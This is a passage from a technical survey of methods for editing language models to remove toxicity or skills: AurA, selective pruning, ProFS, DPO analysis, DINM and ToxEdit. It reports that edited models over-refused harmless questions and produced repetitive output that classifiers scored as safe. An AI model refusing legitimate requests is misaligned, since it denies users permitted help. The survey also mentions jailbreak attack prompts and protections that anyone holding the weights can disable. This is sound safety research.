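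Suau and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, scoring both the hidden units of each MLP layer before the nonlinearity and every coordinate of the layer's output. Their score can reflect things other than toxicity, such as sentence length. Long sentences give a neuron more chances to reach a high value, so a difference in length between the toxic and harmless sentences would affect the AUROC.

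### Zeroing, constant damping and AurA

Suau and colleagues compared three edits. One sets the k neurons with the highest scores to zero, and another multiplies them all by the same factor, such as 0.5. The third, AurA (short for AUROC adaptation), gives each neuron its own factor:

factor = 1 − 2 · (AUROC − 0.5)

A neuron with an AUROC of 0.9 keeps 20% of its activation, one with 0.75 keeps half, and one with 0.51 keeps 98%. Neurons at or below 0.5 are unchanged. AurA therefore has nothing to tune, while zeroing requires choosing k, and constant damping requires choosing both k and the factor. Developers can make the edit permanent by multiplying each neuron's input weights and bias by its factor.

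Many neurons with an AUROC just above 0.5 are not experts. With 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless sentences, the AUROC of a neuron unrelated to toxicity has a standard deviation of about 0.014, so about half of such neurons score slightly above 0.5 by chance. AurA reduces their activations by only a few percent. When Suau and colleagues instead zeroed every neuron above 0.5 in MPT-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.98 to over 1,000.

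### How much toxicity the edits remove

The main test used RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that tend to draw toxic continuations from language models. Suau and colleagues sampled 5,000 openings and generated 25 continuations of each. The toxicity score is the share of openings for which a classifier judged at least one continuation toxic. They tested models with 1.5 to 40 billion parameters:

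| Model | Toxicity: unedited | Zeroing | AurA | Perplexity: unedited | Zeroing | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
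| Llama 2 (7B) | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA removes much more toxicity than zeroing in the first five models. In Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, zeroing removes more, with slightly lower perplexity. The comparison favours zeroing somewhat, because Suau and colleagues report each model's zeroing result at the k that gave the lowest toxicity without raising perplexity by 2 or more. Zeroing is risky without such a search, because toxicity can rise again if too many neurons are zeroed. In MPT-7B, this happened beyond about 2,000 neurons, and perplexity rose too.

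AurA is not always the best form of damping. In MPT-7B, damping by a constant factor of 0.5 with a tuned k cut toxicity 2.3-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for AurA, but it raised perplexity by 0.92 instead of 0.34. In Mistral-7B, the best constant factor was 0, which is the same as zeroing. The results support AurA as a safe default for a developer who cannot tune the edit for each model, but they do not show that damping is better than zeroing in general.

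Suau and colleagues suspect that architecture explains the exceptions, since Llama 2 and Mistral-7B use gated MLP layers, in which each hidden unit multiplies two dot products. AurA scales the two separately, so halving both leaves roughly a quarter of the unit's activation. This could be why AurA raises perplexity more in these two models than in the others, but it does not explain why zeroing works so well in them. Most later models also have gated layers, so the results from these two may apply to current models better than those from the other five.

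The choice of neurons matters. Damping random neurons in MPT-7B raised perplexity and barely changed toxicity. On phone numbers, however, choosing neurons at random had about half of DEPN's effect.

Perplexity doesn't capture all of the damage. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, AurA cut Falcon-7B's score from 38.2% to 22.7%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which rejects "The Orioles come from Baltimore" when the expected answer is "Baltimore", but a loss of about 9 points remains after allowing for such answers. In Llama 2, zeroing cut the TriviaQA score from 49.0% to 31.8%, while AurA cut it only to 46.4%. This weakens the case for zeroing in that model. The gap was smaller in Mistral-7B, which scored 52.8% with zeroing and 56.7% with AurA.

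People who compared continuations with and without AurA mostly agreed with the classifier. They judged the edited model's text less toxic in 35% of cases and more toxic in 14%. But they also judged it less coherent in 32% of cases and more coherent in 14%. For Llama 2, they judged it less coherent in 50% of cases and more coherent in 7%.

The edit also depends on the sentences used to find the neurons. Suau and colleagues gave hostile instructions to an instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B, and on average AurA halved the toxicity of its responses. But when the instruction was to write like a "combative, unethical, and foolish person", toxicity fell only from 0.767 to 0.697. They suggest that the toxic comments used in the search did not cover being unethical or foolish, so it missed the relevant neurons.

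Later work has reused and improved on AurA. *SGM* (2025) uses the same score and factor in models that handle images as well as text, but changes only neurons above a chosen threshold. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, from the same group at Apple, question scaling activations toward zero. Suppose a neuron averages 6 on toxic text and 4 on harmless text. A factor of 0.5 turns these into 3 and 2, so both kinds of text now produce unusual values. Their method instead fits a linear map that moves the toxic values onto the harmless ones, turning 6 into 4. It cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma2-2B and 4.3 in Llama3-8B, compared with 2.0 and 3.1 for AurA.

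### Selective pruning

AUROC takes no account of how much a neuron contributes to everything else the model does. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, built this into the score by comparing a neuron's importance on a forget set and a retain set:

score = importance on forget set / (importance on retain set + ε)

Importance is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6. A neuron that averages 2.0 on code and 1.5 on ordinary text is more active on code than the first, but it scores only about 1.3 because it is also very active on ordinary text. Selective pruning deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recomputes the scores on the pruned model and repeats. Repeating helps because other parts of a network sometimes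 take over the function of the deleted neurons.

Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove programming ability while keeping performance on general text. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, accuracy at predicting the next token of code had fallen by about 35% when accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%. Reducing accuracy on code by 80% also reduced accuracy on general text by 20%. Code and general text are therefore only partly separable at the level of neurons. Separating Python from other programming languages was harder.

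The results also differed between model families. In OPT-1.3B, pruning MLP neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 percentage points between the accuracy lost on code and on general text, while pruning units in the attention layers produced a gap of only 28.4 points. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were about equal, at 46.2 and 46.6 points. OPT was trained with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, and Pythia was not. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, but the two model families also differ in other ways.

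Selective pruning worked well on toxicity. Removing 6.5% of the attention units in GPT-2 Large cut the share of toxic comments among 1,000 generated ones from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5. In Llama 2, the share fell from 1.5% to zero, with a loss of 0.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The starting rates were low, however, as 1.5% is only 15 comments. Since removing attention units was enough to detoxify GPT-2 Large, toxicity does not seem to depend on MLP neurons alone.

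Pochinkov and Schoots expect pruning to remove a behaviour entirely, where other methods might only hide it. They did not check this with a relearning test, because of the resources it would have required. They also leave open whether pruning removes a model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text formatted like code.

### Shifting neurons to remove a skill

*Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* (Li, Sun and Weng, 2025) found that neurons highly active on programming terms also responded to numbers, and concluded that deleting them would do too much damage. Its method, Neuron Adjust, instead moves a neuron's value towards what is normal for a skill the model should keep.

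Before any editing, they run the model on both sets and record the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's value before the nonlinearity. They select the neurons whose mean is highest on the forget set relative to the retain set, typically between 0.5% and 3% of the total. Whenever the model runs, the method checks which of the two bell curves makes a selected neuron's current value v more likely. If it is the forget curve, the method usually replaces v with

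new v = μ(retain) − σ(retain) · (v − μ(forget)) / σ(forget)

Suppose the neuron has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 on code, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 on mathematics. A value of 8 is one standard deviation above the code mean, so the new value is one standard deviation below the mathematics mean, which is 0. This reversal acts as a penalty, because values further above the code mean are replaced with lower ones. The replacement is random, and its probability grows with how much better the forget curve fits.

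Li and colleagues tried to remove either Python programming or primary-school mathematics from four models, the largest of which was Llama-3-70B. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill and hardly affected MMLU scores, although removing mathematics also removed some programming ability. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so typical results are probably somewhat worse.

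In tests by Li and colleagues, selective pruning did well at removing mathematics while keeping programming. When they tried to remove programming and keep mathematics, it failed completely, and the model wrote nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons, fewer than 50 in a model like Llama-3-8B. They attribute the failure to neurons that the two skills share. The retain set may also have contributed. Pochinkov and Schoots had protected general text, but a retain set of mathematics problems doesn't protect neurons that respond little to mathematics but that the model needs for other things.

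Neuron Adjust could remove Llama-3-8B's comprehension of English, Spanish or Hindi fairly cleanly. But removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also damaged at least one other language, presumably because the languages share neurons.

Their second method, Key Space Detection, performed best, usually cutting the target skill by over 80% and other abilities by less than 10%. It draws a box around the activations that the forget set produces in an MLP layer. If a new query falls inside the box, the system stops and returns "Your query is not valid." This check uses all the layer's neurons together, but it only blocks queries and leaves the skill intact. Both Key Space Detection and Neuron Adjust work only while the model is running and change no weights, so anyone with a copy of the model could switch them off.

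### Deleting toxic memories

Researchers can also look for the source of toxicity with causal tracing, which tests a layer's effect directly instead of measuring activity on toxic text. Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*. They collected 1,298 harmless-looking prompts that led GPT-2-XL to produce toxic text. For each prompt, they corrupted the most suggestive phrase, then restored the original internal state at one place at a time and measured how much the probability of the toxic word recovered. On average, restoring the first six MLP layers had the greatest effect.

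They then used MEMIT, a method for editing facts in MLP weights, to make the prompts lead to a stock refusal. To test whether tracing had found the right place, they also edited layers chosen at random:

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| Several, chosen by causal tracing | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several, chosen at random | 28.6% | 106.1 |

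The paper's headline figure, a fall from 62.9% to 28.6%, comes from editing random layers. Editing the layers that tracing had identified did much worse at almost the same perplexity. But random edits tended to produce broken text, which may count as non-toxic because it makes no sense. GPT-3.5 rated the text as more coherent after edits to the traced layers than after random edits.

Das and colleagues also tried deletion, which lowers the probability of the toxic word without specifying a replacement. On about 100 of the prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, compared with 31.3% for editing the same layers, and coherence was better. Perplexity was still 102.4, nearly a third above that of the unedited model. They tested the model only on prompts they had edited, so it is unclear whether either technique makes GPT-2-XL less toxic in general.

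### Detecting a topic and producing it

AUROC and activity ratios measure what makes a neuron active, but not what it then adds to the residual stream, which is how it affects the model's output. In the key-value picture of an MLP layer, they describe the key but not the value. A neuron might respond to insults because later layers use its output to represent the text as insulting, perhaps so that the model can answer calmly. Damping such a neuron would make the model worse at recognising abuse.

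Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Experts*, raise this objection to AurA and similar methods, and also point out that most of the "experts" are weak. In a Mistral model, 23% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5 on toxic comments, but only 9% exceeded 0.55. This is a greater problem for zeroing than for AurA, which barely changes neurons so close to chance. When they ran AurA on Llama 2, perplexity rose to 19.3, far above the 7.96 that Suau and colleagues reported. Their own method damps directions in the final layer, which converts the model's internal vector into scores for the next token. It left slightly more outputs toxic than AurA did (4.7% against 3.6%), but perplexity was only 9.8. They still choose the directions by correlation, but damping a direction in the final layer directly affects the choice of words.

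In the experiments by Suau and colleagues, damping the selected neurons reduces toxicity and damping random ones does not, so the selected group must have some causal influence on what the model writes. Some of these neurons probably help to produce toxic text, although the experiment does not identify which ones. If they only detected toxicity, damping them could still make the model less likely to continue an abusive opening in the same style, but it should do little when the opening is harmless. Yet AurA cut Falcon-7B's toxicity from 0.286 to 0.087 on openings rated as non-toxic.

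Choosing neurons by their output vectors does not necessarily isolate the source of a behaviour either. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a kind of fine-tuning that makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They picked the 256 neurons whose output vectors pointed most strongly in a toxic direction and set their activations to their post-DPO levels. This reproduced 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. The rest came from small shifts across many neurons, including some that reduce toxicity and became more active. Zeroing the 256 neurons might have reduced toxicity more than DPO's mild damping of them did, but a method that only reduces activations cannot reproduce the part of the effect that comes from making neurons more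 active.

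## Projecting toxic directions out of the weights

Most of DPO's effect on toxicity comes from small shifts across many neurons, so changing a short list of neurons can't reproduce it. ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) doesn't need such a list because it works on directions. It changes the vectors that neurons add to the residual stream, rather than reducing the neurons' activations as AurA does.

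### How ProFS finds toxic directions

The method starts from N pairs of sentences, each with one toxic and one harmless sentence. Uppaal and colleagues took their pairs from an earlier study of DPO, in which a steered language model generated a toxic counterpart for each harmless text. The pairs are imperfect. In one, the harmless text is about netball associations investigating a scandal, and the supposedly toxic text is about a cancelled netball tournament and contains nothing offensive.

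ProFS then takes four steps in every layer from a chosen middle layer to the last:

1. Record the model's internal vector for each sentence, subtract the harmless vector from the toxic one in every pair, and stack the N differences as the rows of a matrix T⁰.
2. Average the harmless vectors to get μ, and remove from every row its component along μ: T = T⁰(I − μμᵀ/‖μ‖²).
3. Find the k perpendicular directions v₁ to vₖ along which the rows of T are largest, and combine them into P = v₁v₁ᵀ + … + vₖvₖᵀ.
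4. Replace the MLP output matrix W, whose columns are the neurons' output vectors, with (I − P)W.

The second step, which Uppaal and colleagues call centring, protects ordinary language. To interpret a direction, they compare it with the vectors that the model uses to choose its next token, and list the closest tokens. For μ, these are tokens such as commas, "and" and "the". Their step differs from the usual centring, which subtracts the average row. Subtracting that average would remove much of the toxic signal, because the method looks for a consistent difference between toxic and harmless sentences.

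The third step uses singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

T = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors v₁, v₂ and so on have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same is true of u₁, u₂ and so on. The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on, called singular values, are in descending order. Among vectors of length 1, v₁ has the largest sum of squared dot products with the rows of T, and v₂ has the largest sum among those perpendicular to v₁. Keeping the first k directions therefore keeps what the differences have most in common and treats the rest as noise.

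In layer 14 of GPT-2 medium, the first direction corresponds to slurs and strong swear words, the second to milder words such as "damn" and "stupid", the third to words like "disclaimer" and "opinion", and the fourth to "nation" and "globalization". Uppaal and colleagues set k to 2 for this model. But in layer 16 the third direction is also toxic, with words for sexual violence, so the right number varies by layer, although ProFS uses the same one throughout. For larger models they chose k = 10. Some of those ten directions may have more to do with topic than with toxicity, and Uppaal and colleagues warn that a poor choice of directions can badly damage a model.

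### A worked example with a wrong label

Suppose that two pairs give the differences (3, 0.3, 2) and (2, −0.2, 1), and that μ points along the third axis. Removing the component along μ leaves (3, 0.3, 0) and (2, −0.2, 0). The directions that SVD finds depend only on the matrix TᵀT, whose entries are sums of products over the rows:

- first coordinate with itself: 9 + 4 = 13
- first with second: 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5
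- second with itself: 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

The top direction is the main eigenvector of this matrix, about (1.00, 0.04, 0). Projecting it out turns an output vector of (1, 2, 3) into about (−0.08, 1.96, 3). If we had kept the third coordinate of the differences, the top direction would have been about (0.85, 0.04, 0.53), and projecting it out would have removed part of what the model uses for commas and common words.

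Suppose somebody swaps the labels of the second pair. Its row becomes (−2, 0.2, 0), but the products are still 4, −0.4 and 0.04, so the top direction does not change. The average of the differences, however, would move from (2.5, 0.05, 0) to (0.5, 0.25, 0), which points in the direction (0.89, 0.45, 0).

Wrong labels have little effect on ProFS in GPT-2 medium. With half of the labels swapped, toxicity after the edit was 28.15, compared with 26.83 with correct labels. For DPO, trained on the same 500 pairs, swapping half of the labels raised toxicity from 37.61 to 51.40, above the unedited model's 48.00. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that wrong labels have no effect on ProFS, but this is exactly true only if μ is held fixed. Swapping a label changes μ, the average of the sentences labelled harmless, by putting a toxic sentence into it. This matters little in GPT-2 medium because the toxic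 and harmless averages point in almost the same direction.

ProFS is robust to swapped labels but not to every kind of labelling error. SVD finds whatever differs most between the two sides of the pairs, regardless of which side is toxic. *A Data-Centric Approach for Safe and Secure Large Language Models* (2025) argues that biases in the classifier used for labelling carry over into the edit. For example, if a classifier mistook a dialect for abuse, the two sides would differ systematically in dialect, and ProFS might remove that difference. In the same paper's tests, ProFS reduced toxicity slightly less than a separate model that rewrites text.

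### The model behind the method

Uppaal and colleagues justify the procedure with a factor model, which splits each internal vector into a few unobserved parts. For a toxic sentence x⁺ and its harmless counterpart x⁻,

x⁺ = a⁺μ + Bf + Cg + noise

x⁻ = a⁻μ + Cg + noise

The columns of B are the k toxic directions, and f gives their strengths in this sentence. Cg is the context, or what the sentence is about, and a⁺ and a⁻ give the amount of frequent-word content. Subtraction cancels the context, and removing μ takes out the frequent words, leaving the toxic part and some noise. Without the noise, SVD would recover the toxic subspace exactly, apart from any component along μ. The model assumes that both sentences share a context, but the topic words in the third and fourth directions suggest that their contexts differ slightly.

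With noise, the error in the estimated subspace is at most a constant times the size of the noise, divided by the strength of the weakest toxic direction. In the simplest case, with one toxic direction and purely random noise, this bound is proportional to 1/√N + 1/√D, where N is the number of pairs and D is the number of dimensions. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 dimensions, so the sum is 0.48 for 5 pairs, 0.17 for 50 and 0.08 for 500. Measured toxicity levels off in a similar way, falling from 40.68 with 5 pairs to 30.64 with 50, 26.83 with 500 and 26.62 with 1,000. However, the bound holds only if toxicity occupies k directions.

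### Results on five models

To measure toxicity, Uppaal and colleagues gave each model the 1,199 most provocative prompts in RealToxicityPrompts and had a classifier score the continuations from 0 to 100. They used 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO.

| Model | Toxicity: unedited | DPO | ProFS | Perplexity: unedited | DPO | ProFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 48.00 | 36.36 | 26.83 | 29.70 | 29.86 | 32.50 |
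| Mistral-7B | 42.45 | 36.42 | 30.40 | 7.49 | 7.52 | 7.99 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 33.45 | 23.96 | 26.03 | 8.22 | 8.38 | 8.83 |
| OPT-6.7B | 46.47 | 45.31 | 43.49 | 14.67 | 14.37 | 13.83 |
| GPT-J (6B) | 45.31 | 43.67 | 37.36 | 13.24 | 13.96 | 14.53 |

ProFS beats DPO in four of the five models, but the effect is smaller outside GPT-2 and very small in OPT. Perplexity rises by 7–10%, except in OPT. The average score of the four larger models on seven reasoning and reading tests stays within 0.7 points of the original. Editing GPT-2 medium took 16 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 187 for DPO.

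The advantage over DPO depends on having little data. Yang and colleagues trained DPO on 24,576 pairs from the same source and tested it with the same openings and classifier. The training cut toxicity by about 60% in both GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, compared with 44% and 28% for ProFS. In Mistral-7B it also raised perplexity by about 28%, compared with 7% for ProFS. ProFS takes little compute and suits a developer with few examples, but full DPO training removes more toxicity.

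Centring turned out to be essential. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped it in GPT-2 medium, toxicity fell to 9.91, but perplexity rose to 94.89 and the model wrote nonsense, continuing "The quick brown fox" with "urchin". The choice of layers mattered as well:

| Layers edited in GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.00 | 29.70 |
| 1–10 | 74.63 | 38.41 |
| 5–15 | 44.81 | 30.06 |
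| 10–20 | 32.04 | 30.37 |
| 15–24 | 26.83 | 32.50 |
| All 24 | 49.80 | 46.25 |

Editing the lowest layers made the model much more toxic. Uppaal and colleagues attribute this to lower layers processing shallower features, which would mean that the directions found there capture toxicity poorly.

Other methods can reduce toxicity more than ProFS, but with greater drawbacks. DExperts, which uses two extra models to adjust every choice of word, reduced toxicity in GPT-2 medium to 13.87. But it raised the perplexity of the generated text, as measured by a larger model, from 18.51 to 26.43, while ProFS raised it only to 19.03. DExperts also slows the model down, while a model edited with ProFS runs at its original speed.

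Uppaal and colleagues also tried ProFS on broader preferences, applying it to Mistral-7B with 500 pairs from HH-Golden, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the preferred answers. GPT-4o mini judged the edited model's answers better than the original's in 78.2% of cases, compared with 74.1% for DPO. But a higher win rate does not always mean a safer answer. When asked how to build a phishing site, the edited model answered that you can't, then that you can try, will probably succeed and will probably get caught. GPT-4 rated this above the original answer, and Uppaal and colleagues list it as an example of refusal.

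### ProFS as a cleaned-up step of DPO

For a prompt x with one preferred and one rejected answer, DPO minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] ), with r(y) = log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability for the same answer. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both values of r are 0. The loss falls as r(preferred) rises above r(rejected).

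Uppaal and colleagues worked out the first DPO training step for a drastically simplified model, in which the probability of a token y is proportional to exp(wᵧᵀWx), where x is the internal vector, W is a weight matrix and wᵧ is a vector for the token. Each pair of answers gives two terms of the form wᵧxᵀ, one per answer, and the change to W is the average difference between them. If we replace each x with the factor model, this average contains the toxic directions mixed with frequent words, context and noise. DPO needs many pairs for the noise to average out. ProFS removes the frequent words and the context first and then uses SVD, which is why Uppaal and colleagues call it a "denoised" version of a single DPO step.

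They also compared DPO and ProFS on GPT-2 medium. Much more of DPO's first weight change lay in the ProFS subspace than would be expected of a random change, and the share was larger with more pairs and in later layers. Both methods made swear words less likely and common words more likely. But the argument is better read as an analogy than as a derivation, for two reasons. A full run of DPO takes many steps, and the later ones need not resemble the first. The toxic directions also appear on the input side of W in the simplified model, while ProFS removes them from the output side.

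### Four groups of neurons, one direction

After a full run of DPO, a model's MLP weights are almost unchanged. Yang and colleagues found a cosine similarity of 0.99 between each neuron's output vector before and after training, where 1 means the same direction. The neurons' activations do shift, by averages ranging from 0.7% in Llama-3.1-8B to 17% in Mistral-7B.

To see how these shifts add up, they trained a linear classifier to recognise toxic comments and took its weight vector as the toxic direction. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with this direction. The output vector can point towards toxicity or away from it, and the activation can be positive or negative, because the nonlinearities in these models let small negative values through. Neurons that DPO made less toxic therefore fall into four groups:

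| Output vector points | Activation before DPO | Change under DPO | Share in GPT-2 medium | Share in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Falls | 6.9% | 25.4% |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Falls | 39.1% | 24.4% |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Rises | 3.2% | 24.6% |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Rises | 50.9% | 25.5% |

Only 52–58% of all neurons became less toxic in this sense. The rest became more toxic, and DPO's effect is the small net difference. Yang and colleagues also set only the four groups of neurons in the original model to their activations after DPO. Toxicity fell further than under DPO itself in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B, and almost as far in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

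This explains why zeroing a few toxic neurons achieves so little. It also fits well with projection, because taking a direction out of every output vector removes the contributions of all four groups, whatever the signs of their activations. Yang and colleagues used the same idea in an edit of their own, which shifted the activations of the 55% of neurons most closely aligned with the toxic direction by 1% each, down or up depending on the output vector's direction. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models, although the models became somewhat worse at reproducing Wikipedia sentences. This suggests that toxicity can be spread over most of the neurons and still lie largely along one direction.

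Neurons are harder to relate to a subspace of several toxic directions than to a single direction. Yang and colleagues built such a subspace for GPT-2 medium by applying SVD to the output vectors of the 128 most toxic neurons. Its three main directions correspond to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. They found that 74.7% of output vectors pointed towards toxicity along at least one of these directions and away from it along another. After DPO, 74.3% of neurons had become less toxic along one direction and more toxic along another. They concluded that the subspace couldn't be used to sort neurons into coherent groups, and went back to a single direction.

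These percentages are close to what chance would produce, since three tossed coins fail to all match 75% of the time. The result suggests that most neurons have no consistent relation to the three directions, which is expected if most neurons have little to do with toxicity. This makes it hard to label individual neurons as toxic, but ProFS doesn't need such labels. The study doesn't show whether three directions are enough, or whether the same ones matter in every layer.

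### One subspace per layer or one for the whole model

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) examined the question of layers in GPT-2 medium and Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from 2025. They first tried zeroing the 500 neurons with the most toxic output vectors, which lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 medium and 0.04 in Qwen3, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that one has to remove the subspace instead, because other neurons can combine to produce the same toxic content.

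Duan and colleagues then followed the ProFS procedure in each layer with 500 pairs and looked at the words closest to the top direction. In Qwen3, layers 21 and 22 gave swear words, but layer 12 gave "ratified" and fragments of words like "municipal", and the last layer gave "Conference" and "Historic". They conclude that many layers represent toxicity too weakly for SVD to pick it out from the noise. A simpler explanation for some of these layers may be that the formal, official words are at the opposite end of a toxic direction. A direction from SVD has no fixed sign, and Duan and colleagues themselves show that reversing a harmless-looking vector can turn its closest words into swear words.

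Their own method, GLOSS, pools the leading directions from all layers and scores each by how many of its closest words are on a list of bad words. It keeps the high scorers, extracts their main components and projects these out of every MLP layer. They argue that layers share toxic directions because neighbouring layers often have nearly identical ones. They also added a direction from a middle layer to average vectors from the first and last layers, and the words closest to the sums were swear words. This second test is weak because they multiplied the direction by 100, and a toxic vector will dominate almost any sum if it is scaled up enough.

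Across six models, GLOSS reduced toxicity more than ProFS did, which supports choosing directions more carefully. But a filter based on bad words favours directions that represent vocabulary, and may miss insults made of polite words.

### Toxic wording and knowledge of it

A lower toxicity score doesn't show that a model has lost any knowledge. When Uppaal and colleagues asked an edited Mistral-7B for the history of a common swear word, it gave one. It also wrote a short piece on why slurs hurt people, and named the slurs. The edit had made the model less likely to use such words but had not removed its knowledge of them. This is probably the best outcome for a chatbot, because a model with no knowledge of slurs could not recognise abuse or explain it.

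"Toxic" can also describe the content of an answer. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Mengru Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses it for harmful answers, such as instructions for counterfeiting money, however politely the model phrases them. The paper's method, DINM (Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring), needs a single example with a harmful request, a safe answer and an unsafe answer.

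DINM runs both answers through the model and picks the layer ℓ at which their internal vectors h are furthest apart:

toxic layer = the ℓ that maximises ‖h(safe) − h(unsafe)‖

DINM then fine-tunes only the MLP output matrix of that layer, for a few steps. The loss has one term that falls as the safe answer to the harmful request becomes more probable, and another that rises if the model's response to an ordinary question changes. DINM also appends an instruction to every request, telling the model to give the right answer if the request is reasonable.

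Mengru Wang and colleagues tested DINM on 540 harmful questions combined with 48 attack prompts, which are texts designed to get around a model's safety training. These are the average shares of safe answers, covering both the edited request and variations on it:

| Version | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7% | 46.1% |
| Added instruction only | 64.8% | 71.6% |
| Instruction, random layer tuned | 80.3% | 67.9% |
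| DINM | 88.6% | 96.6% |

The added instruction alone accounts for about half of the improvement. The choice of layer matters too, especially in Mistral-7B, where tuning a random layer did worse than not tuning at all. This result doesn't prove that the chosen layer stores harmful content, because internal vectors tend to grow as each layer adds to them. The largest distance between the vectors for two texts will therefore often be in a late layer, whatever the texts are about.

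Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the toxic region, while DPO and ordinary fine-tuning only bypass it. In Mistral-7B, DINM reduced the toxicity of the edited weights, as measured by a linear classifier, by 2.72%, and did not change the activations that reach them. DPO and fine-tuning changed those activations but did not reduce the toxicity of the weights. However, DINM could not have changed the activations, because it tunes a single matrix, which has no effect on earlier parts of the model. A 2.72% reduction also leaves nearly all of the measured toxicity in place. Wang and colleagues call their account of the mechanism hypothetical.

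### Safe scores from broken text

DINM has serious side effects. Wang and colleagues report that edited models tended to repeat themselves and sometimes apologised and refused when asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied DINM to six models in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* and found that most answers from Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B were almost entirely repetition, such as "Car. Car. Car." These answers distort the safety scores because classifiers count them as safe when they contain nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues call this pseudo-detoxification.

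Gentler tuning produced less repetition but also left more unsafe answers. Only Qwen2-7B became safer without noticeable repetition. Dong and colleagues also made ten edits in a row, counting both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. Edits made in English mostly failed to protect the models in other languages, and Qwen2-7B was again the main exception.

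The uncentred version of ProFS had the same fault. The standard version does not appear to have it, since the perplexity of its generated text barely rises.

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Detoxification*, tried to stop the refusals of legitimate requests. Their method, ToxEdit, tunes a copy of one MLP output matrix and keeps the original beside it. A linear classifier labels each request as harmful or harmless, based on the model's internal vector at the end of the request. The model uses the edited copy for requests labelled harmful and the original for the rest. To measure over-refusal, they compared answers to harmless requests before and after the edit, scoring their similarity out of 100.

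| Model | Safe answers to new attacks: DINM | ToxEdit | Similarity of harmless answers: DINM | ToxEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 98.6% | 3.9 | 95.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.7% | 98.7% | 13.6 | 98.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.0% | 98.0% | 66.2 | 94.6 |

Standard tests had largely failed to detect the damage. After DINM, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to ordinary requests had almost nothing in common with its original ones, but it still scored 63.0% on general-knowledge questions, compared with 64.8% before.

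ToxEdit's good results depend on its classifier. When Lu and colleagues removed the classifier and sent every request through the edited matrix, the similarity score in Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 95.4 to 6.7. So the edit itself is about as destructive as DINM, but the classifier applies it only to requests that look harmful. As with Neuron Adjust, anyone who has the weights can switch the protection off, because the original matrix remains in the model.

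## Editing thousands of facts out of MLP weights

Unlike ToxEdit, LAW (Large Scale Washing) changes the MLP weights permanently and keeps no original matrix in the model to switch back to. Yu Wang and colleagues write each fact to be removed as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (James Gobbo, residence, Toorak). After the edit, a model given "James Gobbo resides in" should no longer continue with "Toorak". LAW grew out of model editing, a family of methods for changing or adding particular facts.

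### A weight matrix as a store of facts

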